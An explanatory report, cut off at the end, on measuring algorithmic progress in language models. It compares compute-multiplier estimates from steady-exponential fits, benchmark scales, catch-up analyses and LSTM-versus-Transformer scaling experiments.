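# Is algorithmic progress in language models a steady exponential, or a few discrete gains and better data?

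## What algorithmic progress means and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, or sometimes software progress, and a common estimate is that the number falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level of performance that took 900 units of computation to reach would take 300 a year later and 100 the year after that. Forecasters often extend this rate into the future as a steady exponential. That is more reasonable if the progress comes from many small inventions, which might well continue, than if it comes from a few large gains or a one-time clean-up of the training data, which may not repeat.

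Several kinds of forecast depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware, larger spending and better algorithms into a single growth rate of about 10× a year. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4× a year, which leaves roughly 2.5× for algorithms. Without that 2.5×, five years of growth come to about 1,000× instead of 100,000×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. The loop sustained itself in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs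 combined. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but published estimates of the rate do differ by a factor of ten.

The rate of algorithmic progress also matters for regulation, because some proposals restrict training runs above a set amount of computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators must lower such a threshold as efficiency rises, and it cites estimates of that rise from 3× to 60× a year. After three years, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 27 on the low estimate and 216,000 on the high one.

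### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate the correction during training. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

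At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, which is roughly the uncertainty of a guess among 12 equally likely tokens.

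A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022 together with a model named Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use it with these constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself, and it differs from one body of text to another. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grow. For the billion-parameter model above, the formula gives a loss of about 2.58. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss only to about 2.13. Methods that save compute are valuable because lowering the loss through scale takes so much of it.

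The formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training comes afterwards and uses instructions, human preferences or tasks such as mathematics problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the widely used figure of 3× a year, deliberately left post-training out. Later estimates include some of it, but Anson Ho judged in Gradient Updates, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a reliable trend. This gap is serious because post-training may now matter more than pre-training. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) notes that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training.

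### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier, which many papers call the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to match an older one. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of the old method's compute. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C and the new method reaches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is the multiplier. For example, if the old method reaches a loss of 2.3 with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and the new method reaches it with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, then f(8 × 10²¹) = 4. The old method is the reference model, and a multiplier can be interpreted only if the reference model is known.

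The multiplier is a function of the compute budget because the saving may vary with the budget, although most of the literature quotes a single number. The same new recipe might save a factor of 4 at 8 × 10²¹ FLOP but only a factor of 2 at 8 × 10¹⁸. A change is scale-dependent if its saving varies in this way and scale-independent if the saving is the same at every budget. To find the multiplier of a single component, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or revert that component and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

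Studies report the rate of progress as either a yearly factor or a halving time. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor g each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The halving time is 12 months at 2× a year, about 7.6 months at 3×, and 3.6 months at 10×. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a halving about every eight months, is equivalent to 2.8× a year. Modest differences in the rate become very large over time. Over six years, 2× a year compounds to 64×, 3× to 729×, and 10× to a million.

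### Effective compute and the residual

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was an early, careful study of algorithmic progress in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of networks newer than AlexNet, a prominent network from 2012, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. This figure is a direct measurement because they held performance fixed and counted operations.

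Hernandez and Brown then combined this efficiency gain with the growth in training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest experiments grew by about 300,000×, and algorithms became about 25× more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5 million× increase in "effective compute". This figure is meant to estimate how much more compute a developer with 2012 methods would have needed to reach 2018 results by scaling up alone. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their work more speculative than the rest. Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models from 2014 to 2023, with about 22,000× from algorithms and about 1,000,000× from physical compute, or 22 billion× together. They added that they did not directly observe an efficiency gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, in their data.

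The 22,000× comes from a statistical fit, and the way the fit works matters a great deal. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the perplexity on a standard text. They assumed that a scaling law governs all of these models, and that each passing year makes every parameter and every token count for more:

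N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the date of the model and Y₀ is a reference year. Fitting sets α′ and β′ so that the formula matches the observed perplexities as closely as possible. The date then accounts for the improvement that size and data do not explain. Algorithmic progress in this sense is a residual, like the productivity growth that economists infer from the part of output that capital and labour do not explain.

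A residual is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so it includes anything else that improved over the period. That covers better architectures and optimisers, but also cleaner training texts, and Ho and colleagues say their model cannot separate better data from better use of data. Changes in how researchers split and score the test text may also have contributed, though Ho and colleagues think the measured gains are too large for that to explain. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling the residual "algorithmic" because the name assumes an answer about where it came from. Some of the effect of compute may also remain in the residual. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that budgets and software improved in the same years, so a gain that only larger budgets made possible can be counted as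 software progress.

Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the notion of effective compute. The small model reaches a given level with far less compute, which looks like a large efficiency gain if one ignores the compute used to train the large model. But the developer with the largest budget cannot use distillation to surpass the best existing model, because no larger teacher is available. Ho makes this point in the newsletter, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate of the same rate, excludes distilled models from its data for a related reason.

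### What each yardstick counts

To say that two models perform equally well, or that one used fewer resources, a researcher must choose how to measure performance and resource use. These choices determine which improvements can appear in the result.

| Yardstick | Better architecture or optimiser | Better training data | Faster execution of the same operations | Cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
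| FLOP to reach a perplexity on a fixed text | counted | mostly missed | missed | missed |
| FLOP to reach a benchmark score | counted | counted | missed | missed |
| Dollars to reach a benchmark score | counted | counted | counted | counted |

Researchers have reported perplexity on the same Wikipedia and newspaper extracts for many years, so it allows comparisons over time. But training on carefully chosen educational pages may improve a model's ability to answer questions much more than its ability to predict the next word of an encyclopedia article. Perplexity also favours models trained on text similar to the test extracts. To compare training corpora from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han therefore scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of using loss as the final measure.

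Measuring progress with benchmarks introduces noise and bias. In Patel and Han's runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below the recipe of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, even though its loss on held-out text was lower. They suspect noise in the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than an older and much smaller collection of web pages, probably because the benchmark favors models trained on ordinary web prose. A programming benchmark might well have reversed that order. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, in which case the scores overstate real progress.

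Counting operations also misses some gains. FlashAttention, which computes a Transformer's attention with fewer slow memory accesses, cuts training time without changing the number of FLOP. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), cites a threefold speed-up from it in certain set-ups. Hernandez and Brown likewise left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. Patel and Han think the omission is more serious, because in their view much model research mainly served to keep very large training runs from breaking down. An improvement that makes a run possible has no natural compute multiplier at a scale where the old method also works.

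Measuring progress in dollars captures all of this, along with better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Hernandez and Brown compared the operations and the money needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 image network. The operations fell about 10×, while the price of the training run fell 184×, from $2,323 to $12.60, though the comparison is loose because the figures cover different periods. Mixing the two measures can lead to double counting. In an example from Byrnes, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60% through engineering work. Its staff can fairly record a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but a forecaster who multiplies that gain by the full growth in the number of chips counts part of the growth twice.

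### A parallel shift or a steeper line

If we plot performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale where each step to the right is a tenfold increase, the points for one method lie close to a straight line over a limited range. A better method can change that line in two ways.

Algorithmic progress can move the whole line of performance against log compute to the left. Every level of performance then takes, say, a quarter of the compute, at small and large scales alike, so a single multiplier fully describes the change. The usual measure of effective compute assumes this kind of shift. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, models capability as depending on algorithms and training compute only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. It lists the scale-free assumption behind its estimates as a weakness in the data.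 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes a constant slope, because it had too little data to test anything else.

The new method can instead make the line steeper, so that the gap between old and new is small on the left of the plot and widens to the right. Gundlach and colleagues fit the loss L above its irreducible part E with a power law, L − E = A × C^(−α), where α measures how steeply loss falls with compute. If both methods have the same α, the multiplier f(C) is constant. If the new method has a larger exponent α′, f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′). They measured α = 0.067 for the LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, both on models of under 30 million parameters. With those values, f grows as C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the multiplier.

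With the steeper line, the better method's multiplier over the old reference model grows as training runs get larger. A developer who adopted the method years ago and has since only enlarged its training runs will therefore show a multiplier that rises every year and looks like an exponential. The multiplier is exactly 1 against the developer's own recipe from the year before. Both figures are correct because they use different baselines.

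There are four competing views of algorithmic progress. The first is that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate, about 3× a year or more, which forecasters can extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues instead credit a few architectural and scaling changes, above all the Transformer, whose advantage has grown with training budgets. Millidge attributes most of the gain to better training data, and Patel and Han's experiments support this view. Byrnes sees a mix of one-off gains, each with a limit, and changes that made models more useful without making their training more efficient.

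## The view that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate

The steady rate that forecasters extrapolate comes from research that began with image models. Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 open-source networks and found a 44× reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, or 1.68× a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a weakness of this method: the result depends on the target accuracy. An old network can easily reach a low target with extra compute, so newer designs appear to save little. It may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a high target, so newer designs then appear to account for nearly all of the improvement.

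In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one formula to many image networks instead of picking a single performance target. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year, with an 80% interval from roughly 1.8× to 6×. They credited algorithms with 25–70% of the improvement in performance, larger training runs with 30–55% and more data with 10–30%. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which forecasts transformative AI, uses this rate as a baseline and applies a separate multiplier in case progress in more general systems differs from progress in image recognition.

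### Fitting a rate to language models

Ho and colleagues applied the approach to text. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own, and 231 of these were usable. The perplexity scores are for three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one from newspapers. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more. Models from the same paper often share a design, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

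They put the effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the date, into a scaling law of the Chinchilla form:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The main version has no irreducible loss term, because the data were not enough to estimate it and including it barely changed the answer. Effective compute is proportional to N_eff × D_eff, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

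Steady growth is an assumption of this model, which uses the same yearly rates α′ and β′ for every year from 2012 to 2023. The fit therefore returns an average rate whether progress came smoothly or in jumps.

Such a formula can be set up in many ways. For instance, the constants could differ between test texts, or the exponents could change over time. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means they fit the formula to all models except one, predicted the loss of the missing model, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred version explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out data and gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so the choice of formula adds a lot of uncertainty. A halving time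 of 1.5 months would mean a 256× improvement each year. Versions with different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, predicted almost as well as the preferred one.

The published interval has also widened. The first version of the paper gave about 5 to 14 months at 95% confidence, or between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2024 gave 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence. In February 2026, Ho published a table of estimates for Epoch AI that lists the study's range as 1.5× to 64× a year. This is the interval of 2 to 22 months in different units, although the table labels it as 95%. Ho attributes the wider range to updated data. The central estimate did not change. A later estimate of 10× a year would fall outside the original interval but inside the revised one.

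Ho and colleagues ran one check on whether the rate was steady. For each year from 2016 to 2020, they allowed the rate to change once, at the start of that year, and compared the halving times before and after. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. If the Transformer, introduced in 2017, had been a single jump followed by slow progress, the rate should have dropped after 2018, but it did not. This is weak evidence for the steady view. Ho and colleagues say the test has little statistical power, and an advantage that grows as training runs get larger would also keep the measured rate high.

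### How much the Transformer was worth

To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues multiplied the formula's loss by an extra constant for the 103 Transformers in their data but not for the 127 other models, which were mostly recurrent networks. Transformers had a loss about 4.6% lower for the same parameters, data and date. Loss falls so slowly with scale that an older architecture would need about 7.2× the compute to match that (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×). On a logarithmic scale, 7.2× is about a fifth of the 22,000× they attribute to algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

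In its summary of the study, Epoch AI says that the Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected the balance between parameters and training data in 2022, were equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress. If these figures are right, the two best-known changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla, account for only a quarter to a third of the progress, which is an important point in favour of the steady view. But this argument relies on the Transformer's multiplier being almost the same at every scale (6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵), which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Ho and colleagues also did not control for how much preceding text each model could use, and longer contexts may favour Transformers.

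Ho and colleagues excluded Transformers to test whether the rest of the field still improved. They estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data are consistent with no progress.

The same study found that algorithms explain a shrinking share of the improvement in language models. Ho and colleagues calculated the shares with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Better use of parameters and data explains about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Efficiency could still have improved at a steady rate if training compute grew faster in the later period, which is the explanation Ho and colleagues favour.

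### An estimate from benchmarks

Benchmarks suit recent models better than perplexity does, but each one covers too narrow a range of difficulty to measure progress over many years. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and a partly different team therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal, with the score rising along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. They then related the capability C of a model to its training compute F:

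C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, the team used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation contains four models that share a recipe and differ in compute, so differences within a generation should show the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, the team could calculate b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain from compute alone would require multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which gives the central estimate of 6× a year.

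By the same numbers, algorithms account for a bit more than half of recent progress. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.3 units of that would have happened with no increase in compute.

The estimate is sensitive to k, which sits in the denominator of an exponent. The first LLaMA generation alone implies 5× a year, the second 4×, and LLaMA 3.1 20×. LLaMA 3.1 has a lower k, so extra compute seems to have helped it less, and the formula therefore attributes more of the field's improvement to algorithms. The team found this result suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude LLaMA 3.1. With the uncertainty within each generation included, the range is 1× to 50× a year. They also estimated the rate from the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, and got about 9×, with a range of 3×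 to 40×.

The same data can be used to test whether progress was steady, although they measure total capability, not algorithms alone. The best single break in the trend is in April 2024, after which frontier capability rose nearly twice as fast. The team did not count this as a detected acceleration because it fell just short of their 2× threshold. Their detection method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

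### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), partly because he measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. If one model first reaches a score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was 10× that year. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models for a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because someone would have to train a model with a 2023 recipe and a 2025 compute budget, and few developers would use that much compute on an outdated recipe.

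Catch-up can be faster because a follower can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing, through distillation or synthetic data, and knows in advance that the goal is achievable. The two rates suit different uses. A regulator setting a compute threshold needs the catch-up rate, since the concern is how much compute others need to obtain a capability. A forecaster asking whether AI research can speed itself up without more hardware needs the frontier rate.

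Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with models' scores on an index of ten benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. For each of 13 score levels, he found the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and he fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up for that level. The median across levels was 16× a year. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×.

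He checked this against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which had taken 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP about seven and a half months earlier. That is an 11-fold saving, or about 47× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it produced around 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the saving in training was therefore offset by more computation in use. The base versions of the two models, which lack the extra reasoning, were very close in ability, so the 11-fold saving in training still holds for them.

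The slopes vary enormously. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell by 2.1× a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell by about 30,000× a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. As Scher acknowledges, algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week. The line is steep because Grok 3 used so much compute. Many of the lines also cover less than a year, so small errors in a compute estimate become large errors in a yearly rate.

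One commenter on the post argued that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and LLaMA 3.1-405B, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16× while the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim but still objected that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and that newer models do more reasoning when they answer. The median seems the better summary, because a single unusual model can change the average a lot.

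Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so he predicted that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by 29 September 2026. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, so the two were closer than their argument suggested. Scoring the predictions requires some care because Scher expected the mix of benchmarks in the index to change.

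### Amodei's compute multipliers

The estimates above rely on data about released models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives an informal guess from inside an AI company in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many compute multipliers, frequently around 1.2×, sometimes around 2×, and every once in a while around 10×. In practice, he says, developers spend the savings on more capable models because greater intelligence is worth so much to them.

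Amodei cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, but says the pace has probably increased a lot since then and that the estimate leaves out efficiency and hardware. He guesses that the rate is now about 4× a year. He uses this rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose low training cost surprised many people, was not a breakthrough. At that rate, a model would be expected to cost three or four times less than US models from about a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, by perhaps 2× on the scaling curve, so a cost about 8× lower would have been normal.

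It is unclear exactly what the 4× covers. If it includes cheaper hardware, it is closer to a rate of progress per dollar than per FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 30% a year, and removing that growth would leave roughly 3× for software. The 4× figure seems to exclude gains from reinforcement learning, which Amodei treats separately as a change of paradigm.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the figure of 4× a year comes mostly from double counting. He points out that this rate would compound to about 16,000× over the seven years Amodei has worked on Transformers. He thinks even a cautious reading gives 3,000× or more, since three very large multipliers alone would make 1,000×. He does not believe algorithms improved that much, and he estimates that core learning methods have improved by less than 10× since 2018, excluding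 the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.

He suggests that the rest comes from engineering that outsiders would count as hardware or compute. For example, a company may lose chip utilisation when it expands its cluster, then work to recover it. Another company may buy chips that can calculate with less precise numbers and adapt its training method to use them without making the model worse, which makes training 1.3× cheaper. Its staff may record this as a 1.3× algorithmic gain, but the new chips' higher rated speed already includes it.

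Some commenters replied that Amodei gave 4× as the rate for 2025 and never claimed it for the whole period. This is a fair point. If the rate rose gradually from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total would be about 800×, well below both of Byrnes's figures. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up so much, because there should have been more easy gains to find in 2020. A commenter suggested that growth in the number of researchers could explain the speedup.

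Another commenter, who said a language model had mostly drafted the reply, collected figures on utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. It was 30% for a model from 2019 on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 on 6,000 chips, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025 on 32,000 chips. These figures support Byrnes's case against Amodei, although the commenter offered them as a criticism of Byrnes, who had at first allowed for up to 20× from this kind of engineering. Engineers evidently work hard to keep utilisation from falling, and a company could record each fix as a multiplier while the net gain stays small.

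Amodei's figure of 4× a year may also include gains from better training data, which would make it much easier to believe. One commenter noted that the policy writer Dean Ball understands compute multipliers this way. Byrnes accepts that some of them may come from data, though he finds this hard to reconcile with Amodei's wording. Amodei gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the figure Byrnes's objection removes. It should probably count as an informed guess about the pace of cost reduction in 2024, and forecasters should be wary of multiplying it by growth in compute.

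### How far the estimates agree

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical fit to perplexity | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models, excluding distilled ones | Slope from three LLaMA generations | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Lines through compute records | 16× or about 60× | 2× to 200× (his overall view) |
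| Amodei | Cost of training, probably including hardware | Guess from inside a company | 4× | not given |
| Epoch AI (Ho's 2026 guess) | All training, including post-training | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Weighing all of this, Ho guesses that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. His guess is higher than the older figure of 3× partly because that figure leaves out post-training, and he says the number might change from one day to the next. Much of the uncertainty comes from estimates like Scher's. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 had similar ability but had used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million.

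The argument for a steady exponential does not depend on these numbers being exact. Suppose developers find many modest improvements, as Amodei describes. Four gains of 1.2× and one of 2× in a year multiply to about 4×, and without one of the small gains the total would still be about 3.5×. Even a 10× gain every five years or so would contribute only about 1.6× a year on average. Nobody can predict which idea will work, but total progress across many ideas and research teams could still be quite regular. The Transformer would then be the largest of many gains, which fits Ho and colleagues' estimate that it was worth two years of progress.

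Algorithms in other fields of computing have often improved fast enough to double effective compute every one to two years, which offers some support for this view. But these fields also show that a fast rate can end. Ho and colleagues, who reviewed them, cite a study that found software for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, became more than 1,000× faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7× a year. A later study found only a 9× improvement from algorithms between about 2001 and 2020, or some 12% a year. The two studies may not be strictly comparable, but a forecaster who extended the 1995 trend would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude.

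The other evidence for this view is that different methods give similar estimates, which Ho doubts is a coincidence. He also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used about the same training compute but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this he estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year. A separate statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also came to 3×, with a range of 2× to 40×.

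The agreement is weaker than it looks, though. Ho worked on two of the estimates in the table and made a third, and both he and Scher depend on Epoch AI's data. Byrnes opens his post with three similar halving times (8, 6 and 7½ months) and then argues that they describe different things. One is Ho and colleagues' perplexity estimate, another is Amodei's guess, and the third is a decline in the cost of running models, which he attributes mostly to distillation. The estimates may also share biases, for instance if the developers with the best methods also train the largest models.

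The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has probably fallen several-fold a year, but the evidence does not settle whether that means 3× or 10×. It also does not show that the decline was smooth, because nearly every method fits a single exponential to the whole period it covers.

Ho has another doubt about his own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3's recipe should be about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, and it handles attention and word order differently. Otherwise the two models are not very different, and Ho does not see how these changes could add up to a factor of a million. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few changes whose value grew as training runs got larger.

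## The view that a few architectural and scaling changes account for most of the gain

Ho's puzzle, that DeepSeek-V3 does not look a million times more efficient than GPT-2, would make sense if a few changes save more compute the larger the training run. Gundlach and colleagues began with a similar mismatch. At small scale, the changes they tested, which date from 2012 to 2023, reduced compute by less than 10× in total. From the published literature, they estimated that the changes they could not test saved less than another 10×. The combined gain is under 100×, but Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of 22,000× to algorithms. To explain the missing factor of more than 200, Gundlach's team checked whether any of the savings grow with training compute.

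Two changes have been found to bring larger gains in larger training runs. They are the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. If this is right, much of the yearly gain since 2017 comes from using these two changes in ever larger training runs, and relatively little from new inventions.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

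An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, components called gates control what the network erases from the memory, adds to it and uses for the next prediction. All the information the network keeps about the earlier text has to fit into that list. If a pronoun at the end of a long paragraph refers to a name at the start, the LSTM must carry the name through every step in between.

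A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available. For each new token, its attention mechanism compares that token with every earlier one and combines information from them, giving more weight to those that seem more relevant. The model can therefore use the name directly when it processes the pronoun. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

The Transformer also has a speed advantage that the compute multiplier leaves out. An LSTM has to process tokens one at a time, while a Transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues count only operations, so the Transformer's gain would probably be larger than their figures if measured in dollars or days.

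### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million, and measured how quickly the loss of each architecture fell as compute increased. They trained all the models on a sample of C4, a collection of web pages, using GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. These models are tiny compared with GPT-2, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters.

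They tested a modern Transformer, with the improvements that became standard after 2017, and a "Retro Transformer" that reverted four of them to resemble the original design. They trained each model on up to 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, because stopping too early can miss the point where the model uses its compute best. The analysis can ignore any extra points from training too long.

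The LSTM was a standard single-layer design with most of its settings taken from a careful 2017 study by Melis and colleagues. The one change to those settings was to remove dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Older LSTMs relied on it to avoid memorising small data sets, but it did harm when data was plentiful. Removing it lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

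The learning rate, which sets how large each correction is during training, strongly affects comparisons like this. For each architecture, the team searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes, fitted a trend to the results and used it to choose the rate at every size. Each architecture got the same amount of tuning.

They then took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted power laws. These gave the exponents cited earlier, 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the improvements made after 2017 shifted the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope much.

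A small difference in exponents has a large effect on the compute needed. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 lowers the part above 1.9 from 3.4 to 2.5. With an exponent of 0.093, the Transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much compute, to do this. With an exponent of 0.067, the LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much. The Transformer's compute multiplier is therefore about 3.6 times larger at the lower loss. The first version of the paper reported a similar increase of about 4.1 times, from 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at 4.4.

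### Extending the lines to large training runs

The two fitted lines also give the multiplier at other scales. At the same loss, the LSTM's compute is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The multiplier is the ratio of the two, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.5× for every tenfold increase. The published fits give about 15× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the values at other scales follow from that.

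| Transformer's training compute | Compute multiplier | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6× | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 15× | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 37× | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
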